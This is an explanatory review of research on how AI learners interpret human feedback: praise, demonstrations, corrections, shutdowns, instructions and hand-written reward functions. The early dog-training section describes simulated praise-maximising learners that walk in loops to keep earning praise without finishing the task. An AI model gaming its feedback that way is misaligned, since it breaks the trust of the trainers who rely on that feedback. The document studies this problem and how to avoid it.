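People can also teach a task by watching the learner try it and responding with praise or scolding, instead of performing it themselves. In the dog-training experiment described earlier, most people gave feedback that would have rewarded a dog for circling through the garden. Ho and colleagues report that only one of the 39 trainers gave the pattern of feedback that would suit a reward-maximising learner.

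The trouble comes from adding up signals that the trainer meant as separate judgments of each step. The dog starts in the bottom left corner of a grid of nine tiles. The path runs up the left side and along the top to the house, and the garden fills the other four tiles. The trainer praises every correct step, which counts as +0.5, and scolds every wrong one, which counts as −0.5. The dog walks up, up and right along the path and earns three praises. It then walks down two tiles into the garden and gets two scoldings. When it steps left, back to its starting tile, the trainer praises it again because leaving the garden is correct. The dog has earned a total of +1 for the loop.

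A dog that maximises praise and cares enough about the future should do another lap, because going into the house ends the day and it gets no more praise. Even a dog that knows the day lasts ten steps can do one lap and still get home.

A learner that treats praise as a message has no reason to circle back for more of it. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) models such a learner as using Bayes' rule to infer which policy the trainer wants to teach. If the dog learns this way, hearing "good dog" again on a second trip up the path only makes it surer that going up was right.

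Trainers could remove the loop by praising steps on the path less or scolding steps into the garden more. A designer could instead make the algorithm maximise only the next piece of feedback. That prevents multi-step loops, but Ho and colleagues note that it also prevents useful generalisation to future actions.

### Trainers who kept praising

The 2019 paper includes the original dog data, so those results aren't a replication, but it also adds several new experiments. The original feedback scale had mixed words with biscuits and electric shocks, and people might have meant the words as messages and the biscuits as incentives. In one new experiment, the researchers gave 40 people a scale with only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub and biscuit) and another 40 a scale with only words. Thirty-six people in the first group and 35 in the second gave feedback that contained a loop, so people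 seem to use biscuits much as they use words.

Another 41 people trained a scripted dog that behaved perfectly for seven straight days. Their praise for steps along the path fell by about 0.05 a day, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the dog then walked the six-step lap, it earned 0.19 on average, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. So weaning can reduce the reward from a loop, although the trainers still praised steps along the path and other loops may have remained. Weaning also creates a different problem, because a learner that took the amount of praise as a measure of quality would conclude that its perfect walks were getting worse.

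None of these dogs could exploit the praise, so the researchers replaced them with algorithms that learned from it. They ran three experiments with 180 people each. Two showed a dog, and the third showed Alex, a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without dirtying a white carpet. Each person trained one of six algorithms for ten simulated days. Four maximised praise, and two treated it as evidence about the target policy.

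People taught both kinds of learner to stay on the path. They had more success teaching the whole task to the learners that treated praise as evidence, while the praise-maximisers often walked in loops that kept earning praise and never finished the task. Praise-maximisers that planned ahead generally did worse at the task than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding these loops.

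In simulations, an artificial trainer gave a large reward for entering the house from the path and mild punishments for entering the garden or walking backwards. All six algorithms eventually learned the task from this trainer. The human trainers didn't move towards that strategy. They praised steps along the path about as much whether or not the learner was exploiting the praise. In the first of the three experiments, they gave slightly more praise to the planners than to the trial-and-error learners. Removing the algorithms' random steps, which could have made the circling look like noise, didn't change the trainers' approach.

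Ho and colleagues conclude that people persist in using feedback as communication even when it fails. Inattention seems an unlikely explanation, because in the experiment with the perfect dog, trainers' ratings of its ability correlated at 0.93 with its programmed skill while it was improving. But the trainers of the algorithms could not have known that some learners maximised praise. A dog that turns round at the door looks much like one that hasn't understood yet, and a sensible teacher might respond to both with more encouragement.

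Communicative feedback suits human learners better. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment with a message to work as well as a harmful one. The 2019 paper also describes older studies in which people took praise badly, and criticism well, if they thought the teacher already knew their ability. Praise for something easy can suggest that the teacher expects little of you.

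### When people know they are training an AI

The trainers knew that their dogs and children were virtual, but the researchers didn't present the learners as AI systems or robots. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) told people that they were training an AI. (This is Chien-Ju Ho, not the Mark Ho of the dog experiments.) The study used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so someone who wanted only money from a single round would accept any positive offer.

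WashU's report *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, in which participants responded to offers from other people or from an AI. Those who knew that their answers would train an AI to make offers were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them a few dollars. According to the report, this change persisted after the researchers told participants that their decisions would no longer train the AI.

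Unlike the players on the coloured tiles, these people had no partner whose score depended on how well they taught. They changed their answers just because they knew how the answers would be used. Suppose someone would normally accept $2 but rejects it to teach the AI about fairness. A literal learner will overestimate how much money she gives up for fairness in everyday life. That error matters if the system has to predict what people will accept, but if it has to make offers that people consider fair, her rejection may be better evidence than her usual behaviour.

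The persistence is harder to deal with because a learner can't recover someone's ordinary behaviour just by announcing that training is over. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) distinguishes two possible reasons why people change their behaviour, an intuitive response to social norms and a deliberate attempt at personal gain. Gain alone doesn't easily explain why people would keep giving up money once their answers had stopped influencing the AI.

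People also adapt to an AI when they want something from it but aren't trying to teach it. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people present themselves as more analytical when an AI assesses them, because they believe that AI particularly values analytical traits. That belief may be wrong for any given system. A job applicant may play up her analytical side to a program that screens for skill with customers, and the program will learn less about her than if she hadn't tried to guess what it valued.

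## Can one rule interpret demonstrations, corrections, ratings and shutdowns?

The experiments described so far mostly gave people one way to signal, but the owner of a household robot has several. She may show it how to lay the table, push its arm away from a candle, say "good", or switch it off if it heads for the cat. If the robot interpreted each signal by a separate method, it couldn't weigh a push against a shutdown. Jeon and colleagues therefore propose one rule for all these signals, which they call reward-rational implicit choice.

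The rule needs two things from the designer. The choice set contains the options the learner believes the person was choosing among when giving the signal. The grounding function, written ψ, maps each option to the learner behaviour it stands for. It is necessary because a reward function gives numbers to behaviour, and pressing a switch isn't something the robot does. The Boltzmann choice model then becomes

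P(the person picks *c*) = exp(β × value of ψ(*c*)) ÷ sum of exp(β × value of ψ(*c′*)) over all *c′* in the choice set

If an option could stand for several behaviours, the learner uses their average value. It then uses Bayes' rule, as before, to turn the choice into a belief about the reward function.

| Signal | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on offer | Itself |
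| Demonstration | Every path the person could have taken | Itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent to pass through the new position |
| Praise or scolding | "Good" and "bad" | Good: what the learner did. Bad: what the person expected it to do |
| Shutdown | Switching off and doing nothing | Off: the behaviour so far, then standing still. Nothing: the whole plan |
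| State of a room | Every state people could have left it in | Whatever people could have done to produce that state |

Sentences and hand-written reward functions fit the same scheme.

### The same path in different choice sets

Suppose a robot has to cross a room. Its owner compares two routes to the goal, one over a rug and one round it, and picks the second. The robot learns something about her view of the rug but nothing about her view of the goal, because both routes end there. If she instead demonstrates the route round the rug, the robot assumes that she could have gone anywhere, so the same path is also evidence that the goal is worth reaching.

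The larger choice set makes the formula harder to compute, because it sums over every possible path, and a grid with four possible moves has more than a trillion paths of 20 steps. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) raises this objection and proposes treating each kind of feedback as an ordering of behaviours instead. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) cuts the choice set to two by treating a demonstration as a path that the person prefers to some random behaviour. This worked better than comparing the demonstration with other imperfect attempts.

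The grounding function is more complicated for corrections. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug over a laptop, and the owner pushes it 10 cm to the left. Taken literally, the push means she wants a path that jumps 10 cm at that instant and then jumps back. The learner instead finds a smooth path that stays close to the plan, keeps the same start and end, and passes through the new position. It then compares this path with the ones that other pushes would have produced. Because all these paths end in the same place, a correction gives no evidence about the goal.

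A push can still have several explanations. Pushing the arm away from the laptop may also move it away from the table's edge, lengthen its path and change its posture. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the person instead moves objects in the scene until the robot's motion is acceptable. The robot repeats the same motion throughout, so only the moved object can explain why the motion became acceptable.

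In one of their tests, a cup stood next to the laptop, and the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. None of the four models they compared could learn this from the robot's movements. One model came close to the right answer when it was given examples in which the laptop moved away. Its designers had given it each object's position relative to the robot's hand. Two models that worked out such relations for themselves marked too wide an area as one to avoid. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so the test doesn't show whether a robot's owner would think of moving the laptop.

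Jeon and colleagues model praise and scolding using evidence that people judge a learner against what they expected it to do. Scolding then means that the person expected something better, and the learner has to guess what that was. If the learner does exactly what the person expected, praise and scolding stand for the same behaviour, so the formula gives each a 50% chance. But the trainers of the perfect dog kept praising its steps along the path when they had little reason to expect worse.

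The learner can treat the state of a room as a choice, even though nobody made that choice to teach it anything. To interpret the pristine carpet mentioned earlier, the learner considers everything people could have done in the room since a starting time that the designer has to specify. If the family moved in this morning, almost any habits would have left the carpet clean. If they moved in a year ago, a clean carpet is much stronger evidence that they avoid walking on it.

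### What a shutdown says about the plan

Suppose a robot is about to take an action that it thinks is equally likely to be worth −2 or +2 to its owner. Stopping is worth 0. The owner switches the robot off.

At β = 1, an owner would do this with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88 if the plan is worth −2, and 1 ÷ (1 + exp(2)) = 0.12 if it is worth +2. The learner's belief that the plan is worth −2 is therefore

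(0.88 × 1/2) ÷ (0.88 × 1/2 + 0.12 × 1/2) = 0.88

At β = 0.1, the two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, so the belief rises only to 0.55. Ten independent shutdowns would raise it to 0.88.

Inaction is also evidence. If the owner lets the robot continue, its belief that the value is −2 falls to 0.12 at β = 1. This update is reasonable only if she was watching and could reach the switch. If she was asleep upstairs, she wasn't choosing to let it continue, and a learner that treats her silence as approval will become more confident in a harmful plan.

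The behaviour before the shutdown is the same in both options, so its value cancels out of the formula. A shutdown is therefore evidence only about what the robot would have done next. If the owner stops the robot because it has just smashed a plate, the learner may conclude that she objects to whatever it was going to do next.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) use a different choice set. They assume that the person can see the whole planned path and picks the best moment to stop it. If she stops it after the third step, the learner also has evidence that taking all three steps was better than stopping earlier. The learner gets more information from her choice this way, but the model ignores her reaction time. If she needs a second to reach the switch, the learner may infer that she wanted the step she was trying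 to prevent.

The timing of a correction can also be evidence about the goal. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) trained a neural network to predict when a person would correct a robot arm, given its motion and a possible goal. They then used Bayes' rule to favour goals under which the person would have been likely to step in when they did. Timing improved the learner's guess at the start of a correction, when the only other data were where the person had grabbed the arm and which way they were moving it, but it added little once the data included where they let go.

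But timing also depends on what people think of the robot. In earlier work by the same group, people stepped in sooner when the robot seemed more competent, and sometimes made corrections it didn't need.

### Why she didn't just push it

If an owner switches a robot off when she could have pushed it onto a different path, her choice to switch it off instead is further evidence of what she wants. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between kinds of signal the meta-choice. In their model, the person first picks a kind of signal according to the average value of the behaviour it would lead to, then picks a particular signal of that kind. The first choice has its own rationality parameter, β₀.

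Suppose the learner already knows that its plan is bad, so the owner had to intervene. The owner shut it down, and the only alternative was a push onto a detour worth either −2 or +2. The shutdown is evidence about the detour only if the learner takes that alternative into account, because an owner would rarely choose a shutdown over a good detour. If β₀ is 1, the same calculation as before raises the learner's belief that the detour is bad from 0.5 to 0.88.

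Jeon and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without crossing lava. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so the simulated person switched the robot off. A learner that took the unused corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, a correction was the better choice, and the person's choice not to switch the robot off was evidence that reaching the goal mattered.

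The advantage grew as β₀ rose. However, when the simulated person picked the kind of signal at random, a learner that assumed the choice was deliberate ended up with badly wrong beliefs and made poor decisions. An owner holding a baby may use the switch because she has only one hand free, and another may not know that the robot can learn from a push. For people like these, the researchers suggest interpreting only the signal itself and ignoring the choice of which kind of signal to give.

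### When the learner is wrong about the options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. She misses a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A learner that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

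The error can reverse the learner's conclusion. Suppose a woman can walk home by a route with three puddles or one with four, and takes the one with three. A learner has to infer whether each puddle is worth −1 or +1 to her. It starts with equal probability on each value and assumes β = 1. If it is given her two options, it will assign a 73% probability to her disliking puddles.

Now suppose the learner doesn't know about the route with four puddles, and wrongly thinks she could have taken a route with one puddle or none, both of which are closed by roadworks. She took the wettest of the routes the learner considers, so it becomes 96% sure that she likes puddles. Adding the route with four puddles to its choice set would lower this only to 88%.

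Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four gridworlds with lava. For each kind of error, they drew 24 random pairs of choice sets, one for the person and one for the learner. The simulated person demonstrated the best route in their own set. They then measured the loss, which is how much worse the learner acted than it would have with the right choice set, so a negative loss means the error helped.

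| Class | Learner's choice set, compared with the person's | Could the person pick the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smaller | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Larger | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Larger | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

The peanuts example belongs to class B2, if the cheaper pack really is the better buy, and the puddles example belongs to B3. Only in B3 can the person's choice be the worst option in the learner's set, and when it is, the learner updates towards the opposite of the truth. The median loss was 0 in every class, but the largest loss in B3 was 24.7, so a few large losses account for most of that average.

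The test's setup makes the losses for A1 and A2 cancel exactly. The best option is in both choice sets, so the person gives the same signal either way, and swapping the sets turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. Real designers don't pick choice sets at random, so their mistakes may not cancel.

The researchers also tested a more realistic mistake in a fifth gridworld. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean the end. The learner's set included one more route, which avoided the lava but never reached the goal. That one extra route gave the learner a very inaccurate belief and a loss of 0.666.

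Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This seems a sensible way to avoid the worst cases, but it also makes the peanut mistake more likely, because that mistake came from including an option the shopper had never noticed.

### A different β for each kind of signal

To combine several signals, the learner multiplies their probabilities, and each kind of signal can have its own β. Designers have often set β to 1, or another fixed value, for every kind of signal. People may find it easy to pick the better of two videos but hard to steer a robot arm with a joystick, and a learner that uses the same β for both will give too much weight to the clumsy demonstration.

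Ghosal and colleagues measured β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops by giving simulated people a known reward function to pursue and checking how often they chose well. The learner then used the fitted values to infer an unknown reward function from five new signals. When people made many mistakes, this worked much better than assuming β = 1, and almost as well as knowing the true β.

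Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. In the shutdown example, suppose the owner hit the switch by accident and the plan was really worth +2. The learner's belief in +2 falls from 0.5 to 0.45 if it assumes β = 0.1, to 0.12 if it assumes β = 1, and to 0.002 if it assumes β = 3. If the shutdown was no accident, a low β only makes the learner slower to reach the right conclusion. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise choosing a low β when there is no good estimate.

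They also ran a small study with seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations difficult by using controls that sometimes slipped. The fitted β improved learning from demonstrations but mattered less for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose which kind of signal to request.

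Such an estimate would be harder to get at home. The people in the study pursued goals that the researchers gave them, and an owner may behave differently when the goal is her own. A fitted β also can't correct every error in a model of a person. In simulations, it helped when people were short-sighted, but not when they overestimated their chances of a good outcome.

### Which signal to ask for

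A learner that can ask for signals should ask for the one it expects to learn most from. In simulations where people made no mistakes, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were best at first and comparisons were better for fine-tuning later. But Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when β is low, even if it is the same for both. A careless demonstrator can do a huge number of uninformative things, while a comparison can be limited to two options that both matter.

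Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared different kinds of signals from an error-free teacher by how many reward functions they ruled out. With five signals of each kind in a small gridworld, demonstrations ruled out the most, because each one shows that a path is better than many alternatives. With unlimited signals, comparisons ruled out the most, because they can also rank mediocre paths against bad ones, while a demonstration only shows which path is best from a given starting point.

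Stops ruled out the least in both cases. But in another gridworld, where the researchers drew the signals at random, stops taught the learner more than comparisons did. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered lava, which mattered most there, while the comparisons were between random paths that rarely differed in how much lava they crossed. So a signal's value depends on its kind, and also on when the person gives it or what the learner asks.

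Metz and colleagues tested six kinds of simulated feedback on ten tasks, such as making a virtual robot walk and merging into traffic. Other kinds of feedback often matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice for training AI systems on human feedback. Descriptions, which scored a whole group of similar situations, generally did best. But the researchers calculated these scores from the true reward function, and real people would find them hard to supply.

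A common rule makes it possible to combine signals, but averaging the models trained on all six kinds didn't reliably help. On one task the average did as well as the best single model, and on another it did no better than a typical one.

### What the rule leaves out about teaching

The rule scores an option by the value of the behaviour that option stands for. A teacher also cares what the learner will infer, and the rule has no term for that. It therefore describes the literal human, and a learner that uses it would interpret even the perfect teacher in the park literally. The rule also can't explain why people stepped back and forth on safe coloured tiles much more often when someone was watching, since the extra steps have no value in themselves.

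The gap is smaller for sentences than for demonstrations. A sentence stands for the behaviour of a listener who takes it literally, so a speaker who follows the rule already chooses words by their effect on a listener. Jeon and colleagues point out that this gives the same model as rational speech act theory. A demonstration stands only for itself, so the calculation doesn't include a listener.

A teacher can still help a learner that takes every signal at face value, unaware that a teacher chose it. Larian and colleagues wrote an algorithm that picks both the signals for the teacher to give such a learner and the environments in which to give them. The choice of environment matters because even unlimited signals from one environment can leave several reward functions possible. If every route through a room crosses the same amount of carpet, nothing anyone does there will show whether carpet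 is bad.

The algorithm first looks for a few environments that together can rule out as many wrong reward functions as possible, then for the most useful signals within them. In tests on ten gridworlds it had never seen, the learner made no serious mistakes after this teaching, but many after the same number of randomly chosen signals. However, the simulated teacher knew the exact numbers in the true reward function, and people use demonstrations and corrections largely because they can't write those numbers down.

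## How should a learner interpret instructions, descriptions and written objectives?

Few people could write out a whole reward function, but most can put part of one into words. Someone teaching a friend to forage for mushrooms might say "take the red one" or "red ones are good". The first is an instruction about what to do, and the second is a description that gives information about the reward function. The instruction helps only where the learner can carry it out, while the description applies wherever red mushrooms grow.

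### One message for the whole trip

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, worked out when each form is better. They used a contextual bandit, a task in which the learner picks one of several options and collects its reward, and the choice doesn't affect which options come next. The options are nine mushrooms. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value and blue subtracts 2. Spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Being red or solid has no effect.

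A guide who knows these values sees a patch of three mushrooms and gives a tourist one message. The tourist picks a mushroom from that patch and may then visit, alone, patches that neither of them has seen. A literal tourist who hears an instruction takes the named mushroom if it is there and otherwise picks at random. A literal tourist who hears a description believes the stated value of one feature, knows nothing about the other features, and chooses by the Boltzmann model.

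Unlike Frank and Goodman's speaker, this guide cares about results:

value of a message = (1 ÷ H) × expected reward in this patch + (1 − 1 ÷ H) × expected reward in an average later patch

The horizon H is the number of patches the tourist will visit with this message in mind. At H = 1 the learner has close supervision, because the guide will give a new message at the next patch. The longer the horizon, the more the learner acts on its own.

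Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a spotted blue one (−1). For simplicity, suppose also that the tourist always takes the mushroom that sounds best and breaks ties at random. The table gives the average reward per patch.

| Message | This patch only (H = 1) | Average later patch | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
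| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| "Green is worth +2" | 0 | 1.29 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

If the tourist will visit only one patch, the guide should give the instruction. If the tourist will visit two, it is better to warn them about blue. If the tourist will visit four, the guide should talk about green, even though nothing the tourist can currently see is green.

The tourist next reaches a patch with a solid green mushroom (worth 2), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). A tourist who heard only the instruction picks at random and averages −1/3. One who heard about green takes the green mushroom and gets 2. One who heard about blue avoids the blue mushroom but can't choose between the other two, and averages 0.5.

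Sumers and colleagues found the same shift when they simulated guides for all 84 possible patches. Instructions did better than descriptions at short horizons but worse at longer ones. Instructions also became more useful with more mushrooms in each patch. A guide can always name the best mushroom, even when all nine are visible, but one fact about one feature often isn't enough to identify it.

### How far ahead was the speaker thinking?

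When a guide tells a tourist to pick a spotted red mushroom instead of a solid red or spotted blue one, a pragmatic tourist can infer that spots are better than no spots and that red is better than blue. This tourist learns more from the instruction than a literal one would, and can use both conclusions in later mushroom patches.

Those conclusions follow only if the guide was thinking about this patch. A tourist who believes that the guide chose the words with the whole trip in mind will conclude that spotted red mushrooms are among the best anywhere, and may walk past a green one to get another spotted red one. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated this mistake in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*. When the guide cared only about the visible patch and the learner assumed a longer horizon, the learner generalised too far and did worse than a learner who took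 the guide's words literally.

Their remedy is to treat the horizon as one more unknown:

belief in *r* and H after the message ∝ P(guide says it if *r* and H are right) × prior belief in *r* × prior belief in H

The learner then sums the results over all values of H to get its belief about the reward function. The form of the message is evidence about the guide's horizon, because guides with short horizons tend to give instructions and guides with long ones tend to give descriptions. A learner that hears "take the spotted red one" should therefore suspect that the advice is local. The meta-choice of Jeon and colleagues similarly treats the kind of signal a person picks as evidence.

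### What human guides said

To test the model, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online to act as guides and kept the 99 who passed their checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists, which gave 2,772 messages. The guides could see one patch on a tourist's itinerary, but not the zero, one or three further patches. They picked each message from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions, and never learned what the tourists did with it.

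People mostly gave instructions to tourists with one patch to visit and descriptions to the rest. Of the 99 people, 93 used both forms at least once, three gave only instructions, and three gave only descriptions.

The researchers then fed the messages to different learners and calculated how much each would earn in an average later patch, where perfect knowledge would earn 1.75. The literal learner averaged 0.79. A learner that always assumed a horizon of 1 averaged 0.83, and one that always assumed 4 averaged 0.91. A learner that knew the true horizon averaged 0.93, and one that inferred it averaged 0.94. The difference between these last two is tiny but statistically reliable, and the researchers attributed it to people not following the model exactly, even with an itinerary in front of them.

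Assuming too long a horizon did less harm here than in the simulation, probably because about two-thirds of these tourists had later patches to visit. The researchers also tuned the guides' rationality parameter on the same messages, which slightly inflates the pragmatic learners' results.

Compared with literal interpretation, pragmatic inference raised the average reward by 0.42 on the 1,203 instructions but lowered it by 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions. It did worse on descriptions because it assumes a guide who will exaggerate to get results, while the human guides almost always told the truth. In the model, a tourist with β = 3 who thinks spots are worth 1 will choose a spotted mushroom over an otherwise identical plain one 95% of the time, and one who thinks they are worth 2 will do so 99.8% of the time, so the guide prefers to say 2. A learner that expects this exaggeration partly discounts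 the number it hears. The reward figures imply that a learner that took descriptions literally and interpreted only the instructions pragmatically would have averaged about 0.97, better than any learner in the study.

Hearing a message also saved the learner some trial and error. Over 25 picks, a learner with no advice fell 12.14 points short of the best possible total. With one message, a literal learner fell 10.23 points short, and a learner that also inferred the horizon fell 9.55 points short. *Language and Experience* (2025) applies a similar idea to a harder problem, in which the learner must combine what people tell it with its own attempts to learn how an unfamiliar environment works.

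Like the players on the coloured tiles, the guides knew the exact reward function, which makes teaching easier than it would be at home.

### A programmer's reward function is also a message

Programmers also write reward functions with certain situations in mind, and the system may end up in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later comes across lava, which the function doesn't penalise because she never thought of it. If the robot takes the function literally, it may drive into the lava.

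In inverse reward design, the learner treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that Alice probably wrote something that works well in the environment she was designing for:

P(Alice writes *w* if *r* is right) ∝ exp(β × value, by *r*, of what a robot following *w* would do in the training environment)

Here β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. If she had set the penalty for grass badly wrong, Rob would have behaved badly in training, so the penalty she wrote is good evidence of what she thinks of grass. But there was no lava in training, so the same function would have worked equally well whatever she thinks of lava, and Rob can't infer anything about lava from it.

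Uncertainty alone doesn't keep Rob out of the lava. Suppose Rob thinks that crossing lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and that a shortcut across it saves 3 points of travel time. On average the shortcut gains 3 points, so a robot that maximises expected reward will take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have Rob plan for the worst reward function it still considers possible. Under that function the shortcut loses 7 points, so Rob goes round.

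The calculation takes a lot of computing, because Rob has to consider every reward function Alice could have written and work out what each would have made it do. One approximation is to work out how a robot with the written reward would behave in training, then treat that behaviour as β demonstrations from Alice and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The better Rob assumes Alice is at writing reward functions, the larger β is.

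The researchers tested this in a gridworld called Lavaland, where the training maps had no lava and the test maps were 5% lava. The cautious robot entered the lava less often than the literal one. In another version, two sensors agreed about every tile in training, but on the test map one of them misidentified some tiles as the target. Alice's function relied on that sensor. The cautious robot accounted for the fact that a function using the other sensor would have worked equally well in training, so it headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

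In the hardest version, the robot had no label for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each tile. It still did well if Alice's reward function used those numbers directly. If the function instead used a classifier that sorted every tile into grass, dirt or target, all the methods did worse, because the classifier sometimes classified lava as a target.

The researchers drew these reward functions at random or picked them by hand, and nobody outside the team wrote any. Their model treats Alice's errors as independent, but errors might be harder to correct for if programmers all forget the same kind of thing. The true reward also has to be among those the learner considers. In the original version, the learner considered only weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires the written reward to be a weighted sum, but allows any true reward for which the learner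 can do the Bayesian calculation.

A robot that avoids everything its designer never mentioned will also avoid things worth having, such as a pot of gold. Planning for the worst also requires a baseline, because a reward of 0 means nothing by itself. If Rob compares every path with staying where it is, it will tend to stay put whenever it is very unsure. In the researchers' trials, comparing each path with what Rob would have done in training worked best. They expect that Rob will make better use of its uncertainty by asking Alice.

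Rob also needs to know which environment Alice had in mind. A company could keep its training maps, but a passing remark comes with no such record, so Sumers and colleagues' learner has to infer the horizon. But a speaker can also mention things that aren't present, such as a poisonous mushroom that grows in the next valley.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) extends the idea from hand-written reward functions to rewards that a neural network has learned from people's choices, treating these too as stand-ins for an unknown true reward. *RDA* (2026), short for Reward Design Agent, automates Alice's job by searching for the reward function whose resulting behaviour best matches an instruction. Something still has to judge the match, and if that judge takes the instruction too literally, the search will optimise for the wording rather than what the person meant.

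### When teacher and learner see different things

A description works only if the teacher and the learner can both pick out the feature it mentions. "Avoid the lava" would not help a robot that sorts everything into grass, dirt and target. *Show or Tell?* tested how much this matters between people. Learners had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. They saw each object's colour and shape but not its points. Teachers saw the points, and half of them also saw the learner's screen. After each round, the teacher either typed messages or replayed the round while the learner watched.

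The researchers analysed 164 pairs over ten rounds. Pairs that used chat averaged 100 points if the teacher could see the learner's screen and 59 if not, the same as people who played without a teacher. Pairs that used demonstrations did no worse when the teacher could not see the screen, averaging 105 points compared with 98 when the teacher could. People who could see the points for themselves averaged 168.

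The chat logs show why the collapse happened. When teachers could see the learner's screen, 24% of their words named colours or shapes, and they could give general advice such as "pink is high positive". Teachers who couldn't see the screen rarely used such words. They referred to positions and single objects ("first one was -7"), which was useless in the next round because the objects had changed. They were trying to describe the reward function but lacked words for it that the learner could use.

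When the teacher and learner shared a view, words were more precise. Pink circles were worth the most for half the players, and yellow circles were worth the most for the rest. Only the learners who chatted with a teacher who shared their view came to value the best combination of color and shape as highly as they should have. Learners who watched demonstrations picked up the simpler lesson that circles are good.

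Most of the demonstrators just played as well as they could. Their own points didn't count, so they could have picked up a worthless object to show that it was worthless, but the researchers found no clear strategy of this kind. The players on the coloured tiles, by contrast, took detours to step on safe colours. Eight seconds may have been too short for the demonstrators to do something similar. A pragmatic learner that treated these demonstrations as careful lessons would have read too much into them.

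The researchers suggest starting with demonstrations to convey the general idea and then using words to correct specific mistakes.

### Reading a request together with what the person is doing

People often talk and act at the same time, and expect listeners to use each to fill in what the other leaves out. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" The listener can infer from the plates that the speaker wants three of each.

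Their system, CLIPS, assumes that the person has a goal, makes a plan for both parties, carries out her own part and puts some of the robot's part into words. The learner's belief is then

belief in a goal ∝ prior belief × P(her actions if that is the goal) × P(her words if that is the plan)

Suppose a cook is making either an omelette, which needs a frying pan, or soup, which needs a saucepan. She cracks some eggs and asks a robot for "the pan". Say cooks start by cracking eggs 60% of the time for an omelette and 10% of the time for soup, and call a frying pan "the pan" half the time and a saucepan "the pan" a quarter of the time. The probability that she is making an omelette is 86% given the eggs alone, 67% given her words alone, and 92% given both, so the robot should bring the frying pan.

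CLIPS uses a language model only for the last term, to estimate how likely someone with a given plan would be to use those words. The rest of the inference comes from a planning model with its own β. The robot has to leave its own behaviour out of the calculation. If it has been standing still and treats that as part of the cook's plan, it will conclude that she wants something that needs no help.

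Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the system on 30 puzzles in which a person wants one of four gems, some behind locked doors, and asks the robot for help with keys or doors. A hundred people also looked at 15 puzzles each and judged which gem the person wanted and what the robot should do.

| | Average belief in the right gem | Share of chosen help that was right |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 |
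| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Best literal learner | – | 0.65 |

Actions alone were hardly any use for identifying the right gem, to which a blind guess would give a probability of 0.25. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, did little better than guessing. It is now several generations old, and *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) reports that newer models usually fill the gaps in an instruction from context. In 25 household tasks, CLIPS gave the right goal a probability of 0.63 from words and actions together, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

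Two puzzles show where the gains come from. In one, the person asks for a red key but needs two to reach the gem, and CLIPS fetches both. In the other, she asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. CLIPS can't infer which gem she wants, so it unlocks the door that leads to both likely gems.

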